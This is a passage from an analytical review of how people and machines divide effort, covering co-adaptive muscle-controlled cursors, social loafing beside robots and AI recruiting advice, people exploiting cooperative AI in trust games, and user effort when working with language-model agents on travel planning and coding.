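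From then on, the error halves in every round. The second trial matters most because it lets the person move the machine to a point they prefer. The same steps work on the person's cost function from the 2023 experiments. If the person always responds optimally, the guesses approach 0.1 and 0.7, where the person's cost is zero.

Eighty people played the simplest version, which was tested with eight starting guesses. Three groups of 20 played versions in which one or both partners set two numbers. The machine's guesses approached the optimum within ten rounds in every version. The results closely matched the simulations, but people who repeatedly failed attention checks could not continue, which probably removed some of the less predictable players.

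Reaching the person's optimum does not always help them. In the opening section's game, the person's cost is lowest when the machine supplies all the effort. An algorithm that served a therapy patient's wish to avoid effort would encourage slacking.

Isa and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that they imposed the cost on participants, though this made the test cleaner because nobody had to guess what people wanted. They propose trying the algorithm on exoskeletons next, because people tend to walk in a way that saves energy and researchers can measure energy use from breathing. Trials in these studies also lasted less than a minute, and no participant controlled more than two numbers. Many real tasks last long enough for people to get bored or suspicious, and give them many more ways to respond.

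### A cursor that depends on two settings at once

People who control a computer with their muscles have their own costs in the task. The decoder, a program that turns electrical signals from the muscles into cursor movements, can keep adjusting while the user is still learning. Madduri's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), models this interaction as a game and then tests the model on people.

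In the simplest version, the user wants to move a cursor to a target at distance τ. The user's setting, E, is how strongly their muscles respond to the target, so the muscle signal is E × τ. The decoder's setting, D, is how much it amplifies that signal, which puts the cursor at D × E × τ. Each partner pays for the remaining error and for the size of its own setting:

- user: (τ − DEτ)² + λE²
- decoder: (τ − DEτ)² + λD²

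Here λ is the penalty on effort, called the effort cost in the earlier games. The muscle signal is multiplied by the decoder's sensitivity, so neither has any effect if the other is zero.

To find where the two settle, set the rate of change of each cost to zero:

- λE = τ²D(1 − DE)
- λD = τ²E(1 − DE)

Multiplying the first equation by E and the second by D makes the right-hand sides equal, so E² = D². If both settings are positive, then E = D, and either equation reduces to λ = τ²(1 − E²). Therefore

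E = D = √(1 − λ/τ²).

With a penalty of 0.25 and a target at 1, both settings are √0.75, or about 0.87, and the cursor stops 75 per cent of the way to the target. If it went further, the added effort penalty would outweigh the reduction in error. Madduri also simulated a user with ten muscle signals, and the cursor again approached 75 per cent. If the penalty is above 1, both settings fall to zero and the cursor doesn't move.

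Zero effort by both partners is an equilibrium even when the penalty is low, because neither gains by making an effort while the other makes none. This resembles the two builders who both expect a low wall, but here a small effort is enough to move the pair away from the bad equilibrium. If the decoder starts at 0.1, the user's best response is 0.38, the decoder responds to that with 0.97, and the pair soon settles near 0.87.

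The pair also free-rides slightly, as in the opening section's game. Settings of 0.94 would minimise the sum of their costs and move the cursor 88 per cent of the distance.

### When complements turn into substitutes

In this model, the user's and decoder's efforts are multiplied together, and they are complements only for the first half of the distance. The benefit to the user of a slightly stronger signal is 2τ²D(1 − DE), which rises with D while the product DE is below one half and falls afterwards. Once the cursor is past halfway, a more sensitive decoder leaves less for the user to do, so the efforts become substitutes.

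We can see both phases by giving the partners different penalties. If the user's penalty is λ and the decoder's is μ, the same steps give DE = 1 − √(λμ)/τ² and E/D = √(μ/λ). In the table, the user's penalty is fixed at 0.25 and the target at 1.

| Decoder's penalty | Decoder's setting | User's setting | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 75% |
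| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 29% |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A designer can get the user to work harder by raising the penalty on the decoder's effort, but only up to a penalty of 1. Above that, the user's effort starts to fall too, and at 4 their joint effort collapses.

### Fourteen people and an adapting decoder

In the experiment, 14 people wore a patch of 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Each trial lasted five minutes. The decoder began with random settings, so people had little control at first. About every 20 seconds, the program calculated which settings would have minimised error and decoder effort over that interval, and moved the decoder's settings part of the way towards them.

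Each person did 16 trials, two for each combination of two learning rates, two penalties and two kinds of starting decoder. A slow decoder kept 75 per cent of its old settings at each update and a fast one kept 25 per cent. The higher penalty was ten times the lower one.

Decoder effort was the overall size of the decoder's settings. User effort was the size of an estimated mapping from what the person saw, such as the target's position and the cursor's error, to their muscle signals. User effort therefore measured how strongly people's muscles responded to the task, not how tired they felt.

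Tracking improved during the trials, and both the decoder and everyone's muscle activity changed. These changes got smaller over the session, and people tracked better in the second half than in the first, so they seem to have learned something that carried over from one decoder to the next. Because the decoder adapted in every trial, the experiment can't show how much better mutual adaptation is than practice with a fixed decoder.

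| | Effect on tracking | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fast instead of slow decoder learning | Less improvement (p = 0.0001) | Muscle responses changed less during the trial |
| High instead of low decoder penalty | No clear difference in improvement (p = 0.33) | More effort (p < 0.05) and a slower cursor (p < 0.001) |

Madduri thinks the first result confirms the game model, which requires learning rates to stay within limits. But Madduri calculates those limits for a penalty of 0.5 and a target of 1, where DE is one half. At that point a small change in one partner's setting does not alter the other's incentive, so the calculation does not show how fast a decoder can adapt relative to its user. A simpler explanation, which Madduri also mentions, is that random fluctuations disrupt a fast decoder more easily. It replaces most of its settings based on 20 seconds of noisy muscle signals,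 and the user then has to start learning again.

Fast learning helped people in the bar game because the copying machine reacted within a fraction of a second and always in the same way, so people could treat its reaction as part of the task. It hurt them in this experiment because even the fast decoder changed only about three times a minute, and each change was hard to foresee.

A higher penalty made the decoder do less and people do more, as the model predicts when their efforts are substitutes. The penalty did not affect tracking error, although the model predicts that a higher penalty leaves the cursor further from the target. This second result is less informative, because the researchers chose the two penalties after pilot tests, partly so that they would not affect the error.

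When the decoder put in less effort, people made up for only part of the difference, so the cursor slowed down. When the decoder put in more, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some worked as hard as before and moved it faster, and others did a bit of both. This grouping is informal, but it suggests that people care about speed, which the assumed cost function leaves out.

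The research has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) reports that the engineer Sam Burden, one of the study's senior authors, thinks an interface could draw out muscle activity that a therapist would find hard to ask for in words. One way to try this is to raise the decoder penalty. But the 14 participants had no known movement disorders, and none used the interface for more than one session. A patient with weak muscles starts with a higher user penalty on effort, so in the model the pair gives up at a lower decoder penalty. With a user penalty of 1 instead of 0.25, the pair gives up at a decoder penalty of 1 instead of 4, and 1 is the setting that got the most work out of the stronger user.

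## Less effort beside a machine: inspection, hiring and money games

When the decoder did more, some of the people steering a cursor with their muscles put in less effort. Psychologists had found a similar drop in human groups decades earlier. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. In groups of six, each person made about 40 per cent as much noise as when alone. Part of the drop came from poor coordination, since people who shout together don't all peak at the same moment. The rest came from reduced effort, which is called social loafing. To isolate it, the researchers had people shout alone while believing that five others were shouting too. These people shouted only about three quarters as hard as when they knew they were alone.

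People also do less when they feel dispensable. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of Member Effort and Group Motivation Losses*, found that weaker members eased off when only the group's best score counted, and stronger members eased off when only the worst score counted. *Social Loafing*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies by Karau and Williams (1993), found an average drop in effort of 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. People loafed more when nobody could evaluate their own contribution, when the task seemed unimportant, when a co-worker did well, and when the members' contributions overlapped. At least the last two conditions apply to a person who checks the same items as a reliable machine.

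### Checking circuit boards after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the program could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects. They had to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda only appeared to take pictures, and the researchers supplied the marks. Everyone saw the same 320 boards in four blocks, with 24 defects per block. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks but left out five in the fourth.

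Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students who worked after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each picture and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. They also said they had worked about as hard and felt about as responsible as each other.

The time and area measures were based on how people moved the mouse, which they could keep doing while thinking about something else. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking them in, as pilots sometimes do with cockpit displays. They propose recording brain activity to measure mental effort more directly. Their statistical comparison of time and area also left out the fourth block, the only one in which the robot missed anything.

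The difference in defects found is less certain than it looks. The published p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Even if the difference is real, loafing may not be the cause. By the fourth block, students who worked alone had already found dozens of unmarked defects. Those who worked after the robot had never seen one, because every defect so far had a red mark. People tend to miss rare targets even when they are trying to find them, and these students had also had less practice. A third group could help separate these explanations. These students would work alone on boards with the same red marks, after being told that the marks came from an old inspection and that each student alone was responsible for the result.

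The students also had good reason to expect little from searching. After three blocks, the robot had marked 72 defects and missed none. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from limited experience, adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of defects, which gives a miss rate of 1/74, or about 1.4 per cent. A student who relaxed had judged the robot sensibly on its record, but that record was a poor guide to the fourth block, in which the robot missed 21 per cent of defects.

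The pair still did well. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects and the second inspector found an average of 3.3 of those, so together they missed about 1.7. Students who worked alone missed about 19. If the second inspectors had searched as well as the students who worked alone, the pair would have missed about 0.8. Whether this difference of about one defect matters depends on what the circuit board is used for.

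The partner's reliability seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier research in which people did not loaf behind a moderately reliable human partner and sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls beside a robot. They filled as many bags as when they worked alone, but tended to report less effort.

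### Recruiters with good and better advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua deliberately varied the machine's reliability. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

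One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always, and were told how accurate their AI was. Each recruiter reviewed 12 practice applications, then 32 that counted. The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Its figure for each AI group is the average without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

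| Recommendations | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs did worse because they "fell asleep". The AIs clearly affected how long recruiters spent on each application, but mostly because those with the weaker AI spent more time. Recruiters with the better AI, which was 85 per cent accurate, spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so they did not loaf in the usual sense of doing less than they would alone. His other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application, hardly differed between groups.

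The effect on accuracy is weaker still, a gap of one percentage point that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second score, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, those with the weaker AI did better, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls.

In Dell'Acqua's model, better advice can in principle lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort worth 0.2 on the same scale. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, a check adds 0.25 to the chance of being correct, so the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, a check adds only 0.15, so the recruiter skips it and gets 85 per cent right.

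The recruiter is better off with the better AI, at 0.85 instead of 0.80 after subtracting the effort of checking. An employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off with it. Whether this is free-riding therefore depends on whether the recruiter's effort should be subtracted.

Unaided recruiters in the experiment were right only 72 per cent of the time, so the assumption that a careful check always gives the right answer does not hold there. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was right 85 per cent of the time would have matched its accuracy by accepting every recommendation, scoring about 11 points more than they did. On that reading, they overrode the AI too often.

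The published averages allow a rough check. Let x be the share of correct recommendations that recruiters followed and y the share of wrong ones. Then

- recommendations followed: 0.85x + 0.15y = 0.74
- correct decisions: 0.85x + 0.15(1 − y) = 0.744

These give x = 0.78 and y = 0.49. Recruiters rejected about a fifth of the good advice, which lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points, and caught about half of the bad advice, which raised it by 8. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught about 95 per cent of its mistakes. That is hard to believe, since they were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own, so these breakdowns are only rough.

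The extra effort with the weaker AI didn't help much either. Recruiters spent 50% more time on each application but were about as accurate as the AI alone. Their effort would help more in a job where people have information the machine lacks, for instance because they have met the candidate.

Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentages. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would hold up.

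### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In both experiments, people may have done less because they thought the machine had done the work. They might also care less about treating a machine fairly. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* with nearly 2,000 people, who played games for small amounts of money against a person or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with none. Passing therefore makes sense only if the first player expects the second to share.

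After the first player passed, 75 per cent of second players shared if that player was a person, and 34 per cent shared if it was an AI. Mistrust can't explain this gap, because the AI had already cooperated by the time people chose. Second players had also expected about as much cooperation from an AI (83 per cent) as from a person (79 per cent).

In three other games, both players chose at the same time:

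| Game | When it pays to defect | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Only if the partner cooperates | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | Only if the partner defects | 86% | 80% |

The gap in the Stag Hunt was not statistically significant. In that game, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too, so exploiting the partner brings no gain. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have defected there too, because defecting would have left them ahead of it. The evidence for a gap is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken than in the Trust game, with two-sided p-values of about 0.05.

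An AI has no use for points, so a person who keeps all 100 arguably harms nobody and may not be exploiting the machine. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game after telling some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still took advantage of it. But participants may have cared little about an unnamed institution, and the researchers acknowledge that harming an institution differs from harming a particular person. In another game, 43 per cent of people returned a kindness from a person and 22 per cent returned one from an AI. People who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

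The habit may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with the earlier American participants in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. In the Trust game, 56 per cent of Japanese second players shared with an AI, compared with 34 per cent of Americans. Japanese participants who had taken advantage of an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

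Japanese participants still shared somewhat less with an AI than with a person (56 against 66 per cent). That gap was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. The Prisoner's Dilemma results alone were too uncertain to establish a difference between the countries. The data also predate ChatGPT, and people in both countries have since had far more contact with AI.

Players in these games only chose an option, so the results concern money rather than effort. They are also hard to reconcile with the captcha experiments, in which people kept going longer for a robot that seemed to work hard. Those participants shared a long task with a humanoid robot they had watched on video, whereas the AI in the money games was only a line of text in a single round.

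### Why people do less

A person may do less beside a machine because they trust it, because they feel that responsibility is shared, or because they are willing to let the machine lose out. An employer would probably need to make a different change to address each cause.

| Cause | What the person might be thinking | What should restore effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | It has probably got this right | Evidence that it makes mistakes |
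| Diffused responsibility | Nobody will know what I contributed | A record of each partner's work |
| Willingness to exploit | The machine loses nothing | Showing that a person bears the cost |

Trust best fits the recruiters' behavior. Each earned a bonus for their own accuracy, the AI lost nothing if they ignored it, and they followed its recommendations more often when those were more accurate. Willingness to exploit the AI fits behavior in the Trust game, where the AI had already cooperated and one person decided the outcome.

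It is harder to tell whether trust or diffused responsibility explains the result of the circuit-board study. The students had seen the robot get everything right, which suggests that they trusted it. But their instructions also asked for the best possible team result, which could have diffused responsibility, even though they said afterwards that they felt responsible. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling half of the students that the company would trace every missed defect to whoever had missed it, and by letting half of them see the robot make a mistake early on.

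Most evidence on diffused responsibility comes from human teams. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming study by Alnuaimi and colleagues with 140 people in 32 teams. Diffused responsibility and a tendency to see teammates as less than fully human both helped explain why people loafed more in larger and more scattered teams. A machine partner is an extreme case of a teammate seen as less than human, but the study included no machines.

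Slacking with a robot that supplies force may need none of these causes, because muscles can relax without any decision.

### Feeling responsible and paying attention

Working with an AI can also make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans. One member was human and the other was either a human or an AI, and the story didn't show which of them had caused the problem.

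In the first study, people imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They gave themselves 47.8 with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. In the other studies, the gap was about 9 to 14 points, whether people judged themselves or someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap partly to people seeing the AI as less free to choose its actions.

If diffused responsibility were the main reason for loafing, these results would suggest that people loaf less beside an AI than beside a colleague. But the participants only read about the work and assigned responsibility after something had gone wrong. They also split responsibility between the two partners, so anyone who thought it odd to blame software automatically blamed the person more. Someone who expects to take the blame has a reason to check more carefully, but none of the four studies measured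 whether people would. In the circuit-board study, students who worked after the robot felt as responsible as the others and still found fewer defects.

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked people about loafing more directly in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*. Eighteen pairs held three discussions over video with Lisa, a voice agent based on GPT-4o. In one layout, Lisa appeared at the table with the pair and could speak at any time. In another, she waited at the edge until someone invited her in. In the third, each person had to visit her in a private room. One member of each pair had instructions to hold a strong preference, for example that a school on Mars should put science labs first, while the other's preference was flexible. Lisa also had a preference, which the pair did not know about.

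Members with a strong preference reported less loafing when Lisa sat at the table than when they had to visit her, while those with a flexible preference reported no significant difference. This may be because the first group had a position to defend against an agent that kept arguing for another, whereas the others could let the discussion continue without stepping in.

This evidence is thin. The test statistic for the strong-preference members corresponds to a p-value of 0.056, not the published 0.046. The text and a figure caption also contradict each other about whether loafing was lower or higher when Lisa waited at the edge. An effect in one role but not the other doesn't show that the roles differ, which would take a direct comparison. The questionnaire recorded how much effort people thought they had made, and the circuit-board study shows that such answers can reveal little.

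### Getting people to look again

Several of these experiments also tested a remedy, although few measured effort directly. Giving recruiters a weaker AI made them spend longer on each application, but they were no more accurate than if they had followed the better AI. Telling people that an AI earned money for an institution did not stop them from taking advantage of it. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks, but did not test either.

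An employer could hide the machine's marks from the second inspector. In the circuit-board study, students who saw the robot's marks took as long per board as students who worked alone, so seeing the marks saved no time. It may also have led them to miss nearly one more of the five defects the robot had missed. The comparison is imperfect because the students who worked alone did not think a robot had already checked their boards. Inspectors who know about an earlier check might relax even if they can't see its results.

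The employer could also plant boards with known but unmarked defects among the real ones. Airport security software similarly inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags. Planted defects would make unmarked defects less rare and would show whether an inspector is paying attention, which neither search time nor mouse movements did. They would take up some of the inspector's time, and the employer would have to make sure that nobody shipped the planted boards.

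## Dividing long tasks between a user and a language-model agent

In the inspection experiments, the machine had finished with each item before the person looked at it. A user and a language-model agent can instead pass a report, a travel plan or a piece of software back and forth for hours. An agent here is a language model that can also take actions such as searching the web, editing files or running programs. The transcript shows everything both partners wrote, but not how carefully the user read it, so researchers estimate effort from the number of rounds, the number of words or the time spent.

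### Usefulness against effort

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approach called collaborative effort scaling, which plots the quality of the joint result against the user's effort for each agent. With a good agent, quality keeps rising as the user puts in more effort, and the user doesn't give up before it has risen.

The test task was travel planning, in which a user might request a five-day trip from Omaha to Michigan and the agent has to find out the user's preferences. GPT-4o simulated all the users, each a traveller with a list of preferences, in sessions of up to 30 rounds. Effort was measured as the number of rounds, and quality as the average of two pass rates, one for common sense and one for meeting the user's constraints. A two-stage agent considered whether to involve the user before each action, while a one-stage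 agent skipped that step.

| Agent | Quality working alone | First draft with the user | Final plan | Best plan at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one-stage | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-stage | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one-stage | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two-stage | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
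| GPT-4o, one-stage | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o, two-stage | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one-stage | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two-stage | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.539 |

The curves flattened after about five rounds. Shen and colleagues measure the gain from further interaction as the best plan's score minus the first draft's. Every agent gained by this measure, but it can't detect harm from interaction because the best plan is never worse than the first draft. The user leaves with the final plan, which was slightly worse than the first draft in five of the eight rows. Only Claude Sonnet 4 finished with a better plan than both its first draft and its result when working alone. The GPT-4o and Llama agents tended to get stuck repeating the same actions.

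Shen and colleagues also estimated the quality an impatient user would get by quitting after too many rounds without progress. With Claude Sonnet 4, quitting early lowered quality by 21 per cent for the one-stage agent and 35 per cent for the two-stage agent. The two agents did equally well when the user didn't quit, so the two-stage agent needed a more patient user to match the other. All four models tested are far behind current ones, so the study's method is now more useful than its ranking.

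### What a successful session costs the user

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied real users and put a price on the conversation:

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens

The user's tokens represent the user's effort in writing, and the agent's tokens represent the user's effort in reading, at half the weight because people read faster than they write. Shen and colleagues, in a second analysis, had counted the agent's tokens as the agent's own effort. A longer answer from the agent therefore counts as more work by the agent in Shen and colleagues' analysis, but as more work for the user under this measure.

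A session's productivity is its quality minus its cost, each expressed in standard deviations from the average for that task. For example, a session with quality one standard deviation above average and cost half a standard deviation below average has a productivity of 1.5.

Most of the data came from sessions in which people worked with agents based on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to plan trips, analyse tables or summarise research. Of these sessions, 184 produced a finished result. In another 42 sessions, people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a dataset and draw a chart. A language model scored the results, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

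Travel plans with the highest quality rating took between 854 and 60,324 tokens to produce, a roughly 70-fold range. Imai and colleagues call a session that reaches high quality with few tokens a "productive success" and one that uses many a "costly success". The correlation between tokens used and quality varied by task, from 0.55 for summarising research and 0.27 for travel to −0.13 for tables and −0.48 for charts. People whose chart analysis was going badly probably kept talking, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that longer conversations made the charts worse.

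Users' ratings were a poor measure of productivity. Among travel, table and research sessions of similar quality, users were less satisfied with those that took more effort. They were more confident in chart sessions that took more effort, even when quality was similar, perhaps because of that effort.

Imai and colleagues then compared the most productive quarter of all sessions with the least productive quarter. Agents asked probing questions in 44 per cent of their turns in the most productive sessions and 27 per cent in the least productive. The gap was about as large at the start of the sessions. Users repaired a misunderstanding 0.22 times on average in the most productive sessions and 0.83 times in the least productive. Imai and colleagues conclude that agents should ask early, so that users have less to repair later.

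Those percentages make the evidence for early questions look stronger than it is. Agents in both groups asked an average of 1.81 questions per session. The productive sessions had roughly half as many turns, partly because sessions had to take little effort to count as productive, so the same number of questions made up a larger share. The difference in repair is more convincing. Users in the least productive group made nearly four times as many repairs, while longer sessions alone would account for only about twice as many. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and suggest testing whether agents that ask earlier save effort.

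They also caution that tokens don't measure attention, frustration or the work of checking whether an answer is correct. Their measure therefore assigns the same effort to a user who accepts a 3,000-token answer unread as to one who checks every line, so careless sessions can look productive.

Time saved is also a weak measure of mental effort. In a survey of engineers reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31 per cent of technical users said coding agents had raised their mental load, and 51 per cent said the agents had lowered it. These answers were almost unrelated to how many hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11). One engineer wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

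### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that even if agents keep improving, the effort a long task requires from the user will stay proportional to the task's size as long as some of the decisions are new to the agent.

The model treats a task as E separate decisions. A share ν of them are new, meaning that the agent can't predict what the user wants. The user's effort H has four parts: specifying the new decisions, checking the output, correcting errors, and splitting the task into pieces the agent can handle. Each part grows with the number of decisions, so

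H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the average efforts of checking, correcting and splitting per decision. A better agent makes the bracket smaller, but twice the task still takes twice the effort. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which says that extra processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. If that part is a tenth of the work, the whole program can never run more than ten times as fast.

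In Liang's simulation settings, for example, specifying a new decision takes 1 unit of effort and correcting an error takes 2. In both cases, 30 per cent of decisions are new.

- The ordinary agent gets 95 per cent of routine decisions right and 30 per cent of new ones. It catches none of its own errors, and checking takes 0.05 units per decision.
- The more capable agent gets 99 per cent of routine decisions right and 70 per cent of new ones. It catches 80 per cent of its own errors, and checking takes 0.02 units per decision.

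In a task of 1,000 decisions, the ordinary agent gets 210 of the 300 new decisions wrong and 35 of the 700 routine ones. Correcting those 245 errors takes 490 units. The more capable agent makes 97 errors and catches most of them, leaving about 19 for the user.

| User's effort | Ordinary agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting | 490 | 39 |
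| Total for 1,000 decisions | 840 | 359 |
| Total for 2,000 decisions | 1,680 | 718 |

The better agent saves the user more than half of their effort, nearly all of it on corrections. Like Liang's simulation, the example leaves out splitting the task.

In the simulations, effort grew in proportion to the size of the task with every kind of agent. This was inevitable because the program adds the same expected effort for each decision. Liang acknowledges this, calling the formula "essentially bookkeeping". Liang also makes the stronger claim that the user's effort must either grow in proportion to the size of the task or, if the whole bracketed term in the formula is zero, not grow at all.

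That claim depends on the share of new decisions staying fixed throughout the task. Suppose the agent learns from each answer, so that the tenth decision has a 1 in 10 chance of being new and the hundredth a 1 in 100 chance. The user would then specify about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 decisions and 8.2 in a task of 2,000. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but argues that current agents don't learn in this sense during a task. However, earlier instructions remain in their context, which may be enough to spare the user from repeating many decisions. For example, an agent told once to leave tax out of the prices doesn't need to be told again for every table.

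A single instruction, such as "write it in the same style as the rest of the program", can also settle many decisions. Liang accepts that such instructions reduce the user's effort, perhaps by a lot, but expects that effort to remain nearly proportional to the size of the task.

### What day-long tasks show

According to figures cited in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), agents now succeed on half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours. If such a task consists of 1,000 decisions and a single uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time must leave only about 0.7 errors per 1,000 decisions on average. The more capable agent in the example leaves 19, so it would almost never succeed. On this rough estimate, current agents already leave fewer errors than Liang's settings specify, at least when the instructions are complete and tests can check the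 result.

This doesn't refute the model, because the user in the example would still have to specify 300 decisions even with no checking or correcting. Tests of long coding tasks provide little evidence about the work of specifying, because whoever wrote the task description has already done it.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), researchers used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command. Users therefore specified most of the work and left most of its execution to the agent, which is consistent with the theoretical model.

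The sessions also show that experts get more work from the agent with each message than novices do. An expert's message set off about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice's. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work they were doing. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, among other things, Anthropic found 9 per cent more actions per message for each step up a five-point expertise scale, or about 40 per cent more from bottom to top.

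None of this shows how effort grows with the size of the task. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), Anthropic's own engineers stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success on the hardest tasks doubled. Either a smaller bracket in Liang's formula or effort that grows more slowly than the task would explain the drop. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give people small and large tasks with the same agent and see whether doubling the size of the task doubles their effort.

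Any division of a long task also has to allow for people changing their minds. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined it as they went. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) has the agent summarise unfamiliar code and reviews only the evidence it gives. The two then work out a plan that the developer can "confidently hand off". The developer puts in most of their effort before the long stretch of work begins, and the amount may depend more on how unfamiliar the code is than on how much the agent has to write.

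### Work left unchecked and work left to repair

A user can save effort by accepting the agent's work without reading it. An agent can in effect shift work to the user by guessing instead of asking, which leaves the user to correct the result. *SWE-chat* contains signs of both in almost 18,000 real sessions from software developers who agreed to share their logs.

In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's permanent record). Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding. Vibe coding rose from under 20 per cent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months. Developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions, compared with 56 per cent in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure may mean either better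 code or less scrutiny.

The security results suggest that developers may check vibe-coded work less carefully. A scanning program flagged 3.8 times as many possible security flaws per line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves. For code that people and agents wrote together, the rate was only about 1.2 times that of human code. Developers may have been more careful when they helped write the code, or they may have done so in different kinds of projects.

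Vibe coding, in which the user leaves everything to the agent, didn't save much time either. It took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when both partners wrote code, and cost about three times as much in computing. Accepting code unread is sensible delegation for a script that someone will run once and delete, but it becomes free-riding when a colleague has to find the flaws later.

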